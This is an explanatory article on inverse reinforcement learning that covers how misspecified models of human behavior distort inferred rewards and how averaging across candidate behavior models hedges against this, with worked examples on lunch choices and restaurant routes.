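# Hedging reward inference across several candidate models of human behavior

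## Why inferring what people want requires a model of how they act

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. A learner receives a record of behavior, such as the routes a driver took, and returns a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Because behavior does not reveal wants directly, the learner has to assume how wants lead to actions, and a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward with high confidence. Hedging here means inferring the reward using several such assumptions, or a range of assumptions close to one of them, so that the result depends less on any single one being right.

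Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. Economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two fields now use very similar mathematics. The largest real-world use of IRL they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Such an application can probably tolerate an inferred reward that differs slightly from the drivers' own, as long as the routes are good. Hedging matters most when the goal is to learn what a person actually wants, because the inferred reward then has to be closer to the person's own.

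### From rewards to actions and back

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (for example, where the person stands and what is on the counter). The person takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R gives the reward at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

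Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy and infers the reward, which requires a behavior model, a rule f that turns a reward function into a policy. In the framework of *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a person has a true reward R* and acts by some process g, so the learner sees the policy g(R*). The learner then chooses a reward that would produce this same policy under f. If f and g differ, the behavior model is misspecified. The learner still gets an answer in that case, and the answer may fit the behavior perfectly.

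Most IRL work uses one of three behavior models: the person acts optimally, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness (maximum causal entropy), or the person is Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses actions with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the rationality constant. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimization.

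In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed returning a probability distribution over rewards where earlier algorithms had returned a single reward. A typical record of behavior, they argued, contains too little information to single one out. In their illustration a policy keeps steering back to one state, from which the next step leads at random to any of three states, and a high reward at any of the three would explain the policy. Their method, Bayesian IRL, fits in one line:

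P(reward | data) ∝ P(data | reward, behavior model) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each reward was before anyone looked at the behavior. The middle term is the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that reward would have done what this person did if they acted as the behavior model describes. The posterior on the left is the product of these two terms, divided by the total over all candidate rewards so that the probabilities sum to 1. That total is hard to compute when the space of rewards is large, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with a method that needs only ratios of probabilities.

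The behavior model enters only through the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is therefore easy to replace in principle, since a different model of the expert changes only the likelihood function. In practice, people rarely replace it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model and uses it.

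### Four lunches

A person buys cake for lunch three times and salad once. Suppose only two rewards are possible, "prefers cake" and "prefers salad", and they are equally likely beforehand. Under Model A, noisy choice, the person picks the preferred lunch 90 percent of the time. Under Model B, temptation, someone who prefers cake picks it 95 percent of the time, and someone who prefers salad gives in and picks cake 75 percent of the time.

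| Behavior model | Likelihood if the person prefers cake | Likelihood if the person prefers salad | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (noisy choice) | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 | 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 0.988 for "prefers cake" |
| B (temptation) | 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.0429 | 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.1055 | 0.711 for "prefers salad" |

The priors are equal and cancel, so each posterior is one likelihood divided by the sum of the two in its row. The posterior for "prefers cake" under Model A is 0.0729 / 0.0738, and the posterior for "prefers salad" under Model B is 0.1055 / 0.1483. The conclusion reverses because cake is weak evidence under Model B, where both kinds of people mostly buy it. Three cakes favor "prefers cake" by a factor of only about 2, while the single salad favors "prefers salad" by a factor of 5.

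Observing more lunches does not resolve the disagreement. If the person keeps choosing in the same proportion until the record shows 30 cakes and 10 salads, a learner using Model A becomes almost certain that the person wants cake, while a learner using Model B assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the person wanting salad.

Model A is a Boltzmann model with two options, where β times the difference in value is about 2.2. No value of β turns it into Model B, because a Boltzmann-rational person never picks the less valued option more than half the time. So a researcher who only tunes the standard model's noise level can't represent a person who wants salad but usually buys cake.

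The numbers in Model B are invented, but people do show the asymmetry. Dutch researchers asked participants which of four snacks they would choose, and about half named an apple or a banana. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) reports that 27 percent switched to a candy bar or a waffle when the snacks arrived a week later, while over 90 percent of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack kept to it. The effect of temptation here is in the same direction as in Model B, but much smaller.

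Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a sequential example in which an agent walks through a small grid of restaurants in three episodes. In two, it eats at a donut store, and in the other it takes a detour around the donut store to reach a vegetarian cafe. Their behavior model allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives nearby options extra pull, and it yields a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. Without hyperbolic discounting, the inference favors donuts and leaves the detour as unexplained noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 percent (plus or minus 7) judged that the agent preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the model's exact answer, but it suggests that people don't simply count purchases.

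### Three reasons to be unsure of the reward

The simplest reason for uncertainty about what someone wants is too little data, and this uncertainty shrinks with more observations. If Model A is correct, one cake purchase gives a posterior of 0.9 for "prefers cake", and a second raises it to 0.988.

Several rewards can also fit equally well, even with unlimited data and the right behavior model. Suppose the cake always stands next to the till. "Prefers cake" and "prefers whatever is nearest the till" then predict identical lunches forever, and only moving the cake would tell them apart. In sequential problems this happens systematically. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward

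γ × (expected h of the next state) − (h of the current state).

Rawat and Rust review the standard result that this change, called potential shaping, leaves the policy unchanged. But the equivalence holds only for one environment. When the transition probabilities change, rewards that were indistinguishable start to predict different behavior, so a learner's wrong choice of reward may become apparent only after deployment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this ambiguity separately from errors in the behavior model. The separation is helpful because even a perfect behavior model would not remove the ambiguity.

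The remaining reason, and the main one for hedging, is that the correct behavior model is unknown. Skalse and Abate observe that a full account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology, so some misspecification is practically certain. It cannot be detected from the fitted reward alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong decision model the inferred reward remains well defined but need not be the agent's own. A posterior computed under one behavior model covers the uncertainty from scarce data and can spread over rewards that fit equally well, but it leaves out the chance that the behavior model is wrong. The 0.988 in the lunch example is conditional on Model A and does not reflect how plausible Model A is.

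The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The usual behavior model there, Bradley–Terry, is Boltzmann choice between two options. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) considers three answers with true values 2, 1 and 0. Raters favor the better answer in every pair, but they notice the gap between the second and third far more readily than the other gaps. The fitted reward then ranks the second-best answer above the best one, even with unlimited data. In human votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, Xing also finds cyclic patterns beyond sampling noise that no single reward score can represent. Uneven attention predicts such cycles, though other things could presumably cause them too.

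### How large the error can get

The two lunch models are very different, so it isn't surprising that they lead to different conclusions. It would be much worse if a nearly correct behavior model could also ruin the inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this possibility. It measures error in the behavior model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

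Their negative result covers any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. However small a model error one allows, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within that margin of the assumed model in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error of the inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value. The construction alters the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. In their worked example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. Only if the true parameter is almost 0, the demonstrator has a billionfold bias toward a tiny interval around the observed number. This interval can be so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes, and the learner still infers a parameter near 1.

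Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, and they prove a reassuring bound under two conditions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity of both the true policy and the assumed one, which roughly means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Then

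expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence over the states the person visits,

where c measures how strong the concavity is. Halving the model error halves the bound.

In 2022 experiments by Hong and colleagues, reward error stayed small when model error was small. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted or were still learning the task, in small grid worlds and in the video game Lunar Lander. They also collected play from 10 real people and trained a policy to imitate it. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play toward that policy, reward error fell. Chan, Critch and Dragan had reported a similar pattern in 2021. But the unknown reward in the 2022 tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which made inferring it about as easy as reward inference can be. Hong and colleagues also give a three-by-three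 grid where a natural policy violates log-concavity, and they warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could infer a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

Skalse and Abate are considerably more pessimistic in their sensitivity paper, objecting that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. They also reject plain distance as a way to compare rewards, because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing any preference, while a tiny reward and its negative lie close together but rank everything in opposite order. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the environment's dynamics rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true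 one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. Mistakes about the discount factor are realistic, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily (Skalse and Abate, 2023, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*).

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derive a bound that shrinks smoothly with the error in the discount factor. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which rewards the learner considers. Skalse and Abate's proof uses pairs of rewards that potential shaping makes equivalent under one discount factor but not another, and they acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might remove such pairs. A short list of rewards like the one in the lunch example is therefore safer than an unrestricted search, as long as the true reward is on the list.

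Both camps can agree that a wrong noise level is fairly harmless. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a Boltzmann model with the wrong β still ranks policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for the closely related entropy-regularized model, where changing the noise level is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a constant. In the lunch example, lowering Model A's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent reduces the posterior for "prefers cake" from 0.988 to 0.845, so the learner is less sure but reaches the same conclusion. Switching to Model B reverses that conclusion, so candidates that differ only in β are a poor hedge against temptation.

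There are three kinds of hedge. Model averaging assigns a probability to each pair of reward and behavior model (the joint posterior), then sums over the behavior models. Worst-case methods choose the answer that performs best under the least favorable demonstrator or data distribution that the learner cannot rule out. Cautious planning leaves the reward uncertain and tries to find a policy that performs acceptably even under the unfavorable possible rewards.

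## Choosing the candidate behavior models

Model averaging can only move probability among the behavior models included in the candidate library. Building the library means deciding which biases to include, how finely to vary their strength, and how plausible each candidate is before the learner sees any behavior.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, provide a good starting catalogue. They describe eight kinds of biased person by altering the Bellman update, which is the standard way to compute how valuable each state is to someone who plans perfectly:

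V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′)]

For each action a, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, adding the reward for reaching s′ to its discounted value and weighting the total by the probability of reaching it. The maximum then picks the best action. Repeating the update until the values stop changing gives the values of optimal play. Chan and colleagues change one part of the equation at a time.

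| Bias | Part of the update that changes | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice (Boltzmann) | Softmax replaces the maximum | β: 0 is random, large is near-optimal |
| Illusion of control | Transition probabilities | n: 1 is accurate, large means the person expects no accidents |
| Optimism or pessimism | Transition probabilities | ω: 0 is accurate, positive is optimistic |
| Loss aversion | Reward | c: the weight on losses |
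| Caring about the peak | The sum of reward and future value | α: 0 is greedy, 1 counts only the highest reward on the way |
| Short-sighted discounting | Discount factor | γ: lower than the true one |
| Limited horizon | Number of updates | h: how many steps ahead the person looks |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Form of the discounting | k: how strongly the person favors rewards now |

Under the illusion of control, the person replaces each probability P with

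Pⁿ / (sum of Pⁿ over the possible next states).

If two outcomes have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, someone with n = 3 plans as though the likelier one had a probability of 98.5 percent. An optimist multiplies each probability by

exp(ω × (r + γV))

and rescales the results to sum to 1. At ω = 1, a fair coin flip between outcomes worth 1 and 0 feels like a 73 percent chance of the better one. A loss-averse person treats a gain of size x as log(1 + x) and a loss of size x as −c × log(1 + x). With c = 2 this person turns down a coin flip between winning 10 and losing 5, and with c = 1 accepts it.

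Chan and colleagues point out that distorting the reward is equivalent to planning perfectly for a different reward. Someone who overweights losses by mistake therefore behaves exactly like someone who really minds losses that much. Whoever adds a loss-averse model to the library has to decide that the extra weight is an error and not part of what the person wants.

### How much the wrong type costs

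Chan and colleagues tested the catalogue on simulated people, because a real person's true reward isn't known and so can't be used to check the inferred one. Their first environment was a set of 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each of these rewards had four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The learner was given 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and computed the exact posterior.

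They scored the posterior by log loss, −ln(probability given to the true reward), averaged over many simulations. Lower is better. A learner that ignores the behavior and keeps a uniform prior over 64 rewards scores ln 64, or about 4.16. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the person in the lunch example actually prefers salad and gives in to temptation. A learner that keeps the prior scores 0.69, and one that uses the temptation model scores 0.34. One that uses the noisy-choice model scores 4.4, because it gives the truth a probability of only 0.012.

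In the simulations, too, a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality (with β = 10) for a biased person could do worse than one that skipped the inference and kept the prior. Using the wrong model did much more damage than the biases did when the learner modeled them correctly.

The second environment, a five-by-five grid of ice, helps explain why. Moves go in the intended direction 80 percent of the time, falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and two cells hold rewards between 0 and 4, which gives 25 possible reward functions. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because the other is too far away for them to consider. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, although the person's behavior contains no information about the distant one.

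A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter still did much better in many cases than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming a related type of bias also helped. Inference was significantly better than under Boltzmann rationality when the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed a low discount factor, or the other way round.

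Correctly modeled biases could even make people's rewards easier to infer than those of perfect planners. In the random problems, with 30 steps of behavior, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which this happened. It also happened in the third environment, a driving task in which a driver has to merge into a lane with two slower cars and four possible rewards differ in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, and log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of a uniform prior. Some of the drivers who planned three steps ahead cared enough about speed to overtake by going off the road, and log loss fell to 0.690. But the learner knew the planning horizon exactly. Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from a bias still requires a precise model of it, so rough candidate models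 probably won't reliably provide this benefit.

### More types before finer grids

These results suggest covering more types of bias before refining the parameters of any one type. A researcher who can include 20 candidates should probably choose about eight types of bias with two or three strengths each rather than 20 values of β. The evidence is limited because all of it comes from simulation and the test of related types covered only two forms of short-sightedness.

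The discount factor may need more care than the other parameters, given Skalse and Abate's worst-case result for small errors in it. They note that published estimates of how people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, and a grid will nearly always miss the exact value. Chan and colleagues may have seen less damage because their learner chose from only 64 rewards.

The bound that Hong and colleagues derive for errors in the discount factor helps with spacing the grid. If two people differ only in their discount factors, then

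KL divergence between their policies ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The last fraction equals the difference between 1/(1 − γ₁) and 1/(1 − γ₂), which is roughly the difference in how many steps ahead the two people look. Going from γ = 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens foresight from 2 steps to 10, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens it from 10 to 100. Equal steps in γ therefore leave the largest gaps near 1, where the candidates should be closest together.

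Each candidate model also needs some randomness. Apart from the Boltzmann type, the biased people in the catalogue always take the action that looks best to them. Such a candidate assigns probability zero to any slip, so a single slip rules out the true reward. Evans and colleagues avoid this by giving every agent a softmax choice rule, however biased its planning is.

### Biases outside the catalogue, and several at once

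Some errors are hard to express as a change to the Bellman update. For example, a learner can be wrong about which options the person considered. If the salad was sold out, buying cake reveals nothing about salad. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, find that in the most extreme case the learner treats the person's feedback as the worst available and moves toward the opposite of the true reward. They suggest deliberately erring toward milder mistakes about the options, which do much less harm. People also have limited attention and ignore parts of a situation when they plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models this behavior so that a learner can estimate the person's biases.

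Real people also have several biases at once. In the library of Evans and colleagues, each candidate combines a set of beliefs, a noise level, a discounting strength and a type. The type determines whether the person discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether they foresee their own future temptation. Someone who foresees it takes a detour around the donut store, while someone who doesn't walks past it and gives in. A detour toward the vegetarian cafe could also come from a false belief, if the person wants noodles and doesn't know that the noodle shop near the cafe has closed.

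Eight biases that can each be present or absent give 2⁸ = 256 candidate models, and five strengths for each (counting zero) give 5⁸ = 390,625. Survey evidence suggests that many of these combinations are unlikely. In *We are all behavioral, more or less*, Stango and Zinman (2023) measured 17 biases in a nationally representative panel of consumers. Most people had several, and someone with one bias was more likely to have others. Stango and Zinman reduced the 17 biases and three standard measures of risk and time preferences to four common factors, which they interpret as a sign that basic limits on thinking or attention produce many biases at once. A library could vary a few such factors instead of treating each bias as independent, though nobody seems to have worked out how survey factors translate into changes to the Bellman update.

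### Which models predict people best

Large experiments can narrow the choice of candidates. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected human choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. None of 21 other well-known theories predicted these choices better than prospect theory, in which people distort both payoffs and probabilities.

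They also trained neural networks to learn the best version of each kind of theory, and measured how often each model predicted the gamble most people chose. Expected utility theory, which distorts only payoffs, reached 81.4 percent. Prospect theory reached 82.3 percent, and a network with no psychological constraints reached 84.8 percent. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used an automatic search over formulas on the same data, rediscovered both theories, and reached 82.4 percent with its version of prospect theory.

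So prospect theory belongs in a library for risky choices, but by this coarse measure it beats expected utility by only one percentage point. That is a weak reason to drop expected utility, especially if the two models lead to different inferred rewards. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) similarly says that models of risky choice are difficult to compare in practice, because different models can fit the same choices and the comparison takes a lot of data. It treats its own prospect-theory estimates as a compact summary of behavior, not as the mechanism behind it.

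More recent models predict people's behavior across many kinds of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' behavior better than specialized cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, matched Centaur on new participants with models less than a hundredth of its size.

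These models can't be included in the library, because they predict choices without a reward function that a learner could solve for, but they can help evaluate the candidates. Oh and Gobet propose using them to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable. A candidate that predicts far less than this estimate is probably missing something systematic. Oh and Gobet trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On 18 other experiments, only 3 of their 14 models beat an ordinary language model that had no training on human choices.

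Language models can also suggest candidates. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) lists the mechanisms that appeared in a model's output as it predicted choices between gambles. The model used prospect theory for 113 problems and expected utility theory for 19, and its output occasionally included anchoring, near misses and dozens of other effects. This is weak evidence about people, since the output may reflect the theories most common in the model's training data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review for robotics researchers, concludes from earlier prediction contests that machine learning predicts people better when data are plentiful, and that psychological theory probably still improves its predictions.

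Most of this evidence comes from short laboratory tasks with stated payoffs. It is much less clear how well the same ranking holds for someone planning a route or running a household.

### One model per person or one per decision

A library can assume that each person follows one behavior model throughout, or that the model changes from one decision to the next. Write m for a behavior model, R for the reward, and aₜ and sₜ for the action and state at step t. The likelihood of the behavior is then

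- one model per person: Σₘ P(m) × Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, R, m)
- one model per decision: Πₜ Σₘ P(m | sₜ) × P(aₜ | sₜ, R, m)

If the learner assumes that each person follows a single model, every decision adds evidence about which model is right. Letting the model vary from decision to decision is more flexible, because the learner can explain each action by whichever model fits it, but unless the switching is restricted, almost any behavior becomes compatible with almost any reward.

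The evidence favors at least some switching. Peterson and colleagues' best interpretable model blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. One utility function is loss-averse and the other treats gains and losses alike. The model reached 84.2 percent, close to the unconstrained network. Most of their analysis pools many people, so part of the switching could reflect differences between people. But when they fitted the model to individuals, it still predicted somewhat better than prospect theory (mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063).

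Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, found something similar in 93,460 decisions across 2,416 two-player games. They scored models on a scale where random guessing gets 0 percent and a neural network gets 100. Nash equilibrium, in which both players respond perfectly to each other, scored 22 percent. A model with one step of reasoning about the opponent, noise and risk aversion scored 82 percent. Letting the depth of reasoning and the noise levels depend on the game raised the score to 97 percent, but a model that fixed the depth at two steps and let only the noise levels vary scored 96. Letting β fall when a decision is hard may therefore be a simple improvement.

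In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model behavior over time by letting planning depth vary with the situation while the reward stays the same. They train one policy for each of four depths, then fit a network that weights the four according to the current state. They tested the model on held-out episodes from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65 percent of actions on the road and 72 percent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's. These results support varying foresight as a description of behavior, but they don't show that fixed foresight had led to a wrong reward.

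### Prior weights and the cost of a large library

The learner also needs a prior probability for each candidate. Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors within bounded ranges. This is reasonable when little is known, but equal weights over a list can favor one type of model just because someone divided it more finely. If the library contains ten values of β and one temptation model, Boltzmann rationality gets a prior of 91 percent. It is safer to assign weights to the types first and then split each type's share among its parameter values.

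With little data, the prior weights on the models can determine what the learner concludes. Suppose the noisy-choice and temptation models are the only candidates, and the person has chosen cake three times and salad once. The learner concludes that the person prefers salad if the temptation model's prior was above about 53 percent, and cake otherwise. Priors within a model type also matter. In the restaurant example, Evans and colleagues found that the probability that the person preferred the cafe rose above 0.59 as they lowered the prior probability of high noise.

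More data often reduces this dependence, but adding candidate models can bring it back, because each addition makes it more likely that different preferences will predict the same behavior. Suppose the record grows to 30 cakes and 10 salads. With equal weights on the two models, the probability of "prefers salad" is now 0.976, because a cake lover under the noisy-choice model would buy cake 90 percent of the time and the person bought it only 75 percent of the time. If we add a third candidate, someone who picks their preferred lunch 75 percent of the time, and weight all three equally, the probability drops to 0.49. A cake lover of this kind buys cake exactly as often as a salad lover who gives in to temptation, so further lunches in the same proportion will never move the probability far from one half.

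The new candidate is plausible, so the earlier 0.976 was overconfident, and leaving the candidate out would have hidden that uncertainty. A candidate that describes hardly anyone can reduce certainty just as much without justification, unless its prior weight is very small. Candidates that lead to the same reward as an existing one are mostly harmless, but they add computation and provide little extra hedging. The candidates most worth including describe plausible human behavior and would change the inferred reward.

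## Inferring the reward and the behavior model together

A learner with a candidate library can treat the behavior model as one more unknown and infer it from the same data as the reward. The result is the joint posterior over pairs of reward R and behavior model M. Computing it takes four steps, and a fifth turns it into an answer about the reward:

1. List all the pairs and give each a prior probability P(R, M).
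2. For each pair, compute the likelihood P(D | R, M) of the observed data D.
3. Multiply each likelihood by the prior probability of its pair.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results sum to 1.
5. For each reward, add up the probabilities of the pairs that contain it.

For the person who bought cake three times and salad once, two rewards and two models make four pairs. With a prior of 1/4 on each pair, the calculation is:

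| Pair | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers cake, Model A (noisy choice) | 0.0729 | 0.0182 | 0.328 |
| Prefers salad, Model A (noisy choice) | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Prefers cake, Model B (temptation) | 0.0429 | 0.0107 | 0.193 |
| Prefers salad, Model B (temptation) | 0.1055 | 0.0264 | 0.475 |

Adding the two cake rows gives a probability of 0.52 for "prefers cake", and adding the two Model B rows gives that model a weight of 0.67. Model A alone gave 0.988 for "prefers cake" and Model B alone gave 0.711 for "prefers salad", so combining them leaves the person's preference almost completely uncertain. The lunches still nearly rule out someone who prefers salad and chooses by Model A, and temptation (Model B) is now twice as likely as noisy choice (Model A).

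### Averaging the models or picking one

The same answer comes from averaging the posteriors of the separate models:

P(R | D) = Σ_M P(R | D, M) × P(M | D)

Here P(R | D, M) is the posterior under a single model, and P(M | D) is the weight of that model after seeing the data. The weight is proportional to the model's prior probability times its evidence, which is

P(D | M) = Σ_R P(D | R, M) × P(R | M).

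A model's evidence is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over the possible rewards. It is (0.0729 + 0.0009) / 2 = 0.037 for Model A and 0.074 for Model B. The weights are therefore 0.33 and 0.67, and the average probability of "prefers cake" is 0.33 × 0.988 + 0.67 × 0.289 = 0.52.

A model's evidence is high if it predicts the data well on average over the plausible rewards, which is a stricter test than having one reward that fits. Model B's best pair is only 1.4 times as likely as Model A's, but its evidence is twice as large because Model A explains the data poorly if the person prefers salad. The evidence also depends on the prior over rewards, so a wrong assumption about what people usually want can lead the learner to the wrong model of how they choose. If the learner started out believing that 90 percent of people prefer cake, the evidence would be 0.066 for Model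 A and 0.049 for Model B, making noisy choice (Model A) the more likely model.

A researcher could instead pick the model with the most evidence and discard the other. In this example that is Model B, which gives a probability of 0.711 that the person prefers salad. Picking the most probable pair of preference and model also gives salad. Averaging leans slightly toward cake because a cake lover is fairly plausible under both models, and picking one model discards part of that support. If the person prefers cake, picking Model B gives a log loss of 1.24, compared with 0.65 for averaging. If the person prefers salad, picking Model B does better, with a log loss of 0.34 compared with 0.74. Picking is reasonable once one model has nearly all the weight, as Model B would after 40 lunches with the same proportion of choices.

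### Updating as new behavior arrives

The learner can update after each action by multiplying the current probability of each pair by the likelihood of that action and normalizing again. After three cake choices, the probability of "prefers cake" is 0.79, and the salad choice then lowers it to 0.52.

This only works if the learner stores the probability of every pair. Suppose it stored only the two totals, 0.52 for "prefers cake" and 0.67 for Model B, and multiplied them to get the probability of a pair. It would then assign 0.16 to the pair "prefers salad" and Model A, which the lunches had almost ruled out. It would predict cake for the next lunch with a probability of 74 percent, while the joint posterior gives 84 percent.

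*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applies this joint inference to a robot that moves among people. In its running example, a shopper walks toward one of several items in a grocery store, and each pair combines an item with a rationality constant β of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The robot starts with equal probabilities for all pairs, updates them as the shopper moves, and averages over the pairs to predict where the shopper will be. When the shopper's path fits none of the items, low values of β become more probable and the prediction spreads out, so the robot's planner has to allow for more possible positions. The planner heavily penalizes any position where the predicted probability of a collision is at least 10 percent.

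All the candidates in this system are Boltzmann-rational, so a shopper who always takes the long way because they don't know about a shortcut would look erratic. That is probably acceptable for avoiding collisions, but it would be a more serious problem for a robot that had to work out what the shopper wanted.

### Temptation, false beliefs and noise at once

Evans and colleagues computed a joint posterior over a much richer set of possible people. Each candidate person has beliefs, a type, a discount rate k, a noise parameter α (the counterpart of β), and utilities, which measure how much they value each restaurant. The person receives one part of a restaurant's utility on arrival and another part one step later.

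The expected utility of taking action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The person chooses with probability proportional to exp(α × EU), and d is 0 at the moment of choosing. The two types that discount hyperbolically, naive and sophisticated, differ only in a′. A naive person expects their future self to weigh the options as they do now, with the delay still counted from today. A sophisticated person knows that the delay will restart from 0, so that whatever is close at that point will have extra pull.

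An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Let k be 1, and suppose a donut is worth 5 and a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 10. The donut store is 3 steps away and the cafe is 5 steps away on the same road. At the starting point, the donut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the meal is worth 10/6 = 1.67, so a naive person sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 5 and the meal, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so the naive person goes in. A sophisticated person with the same preferences foresees that they would stop for the donut, which is worth 1.25 from the starting point. They instead take a detour that reaches the cafe in 6 steps, because the meal is then worth 10/7 = 1.43.

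To infer the components from behavior, Evans and colleagues divide each continuous one into a grid of values and compute the posterior exactly. In one episode, an agent walks toward the cafe but turns into a donut store near it, although another branch of the store was closer to the starting point. This route is inefficient whichever restaurant the agent prefers. The posterior leaves two main explanations, that the agent is very noisy or that it is naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than a donut, because it set out for the cafe, but not so much more that it would have resisted the donuts.

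In the detour episode, the agent's beliefs and utilities constrain each other. If the agent thought the noodle shop was open, the route suggests that the agent likes noodles, but otherwise it gives no information about noodles.

Given three episodes, with two donut meals and one detour to the cafe, the posterior probability of preferring the cafe is 0.59, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05. The rival model without hyperbolic discounting treats the detour as noise and makes vague predictions of future choices.

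In 2015 Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgments in three experiments. In one, they told 120 people that the agent knew all the relevant facts, and showed them two earlier episodes that suggested it preferred the cafe. The participants then rated four explanations of a new episode. When the agent ended up at the donut store, they rated giving in to temptation highest, and when it took the detour, they rated avoiding temptation highest.

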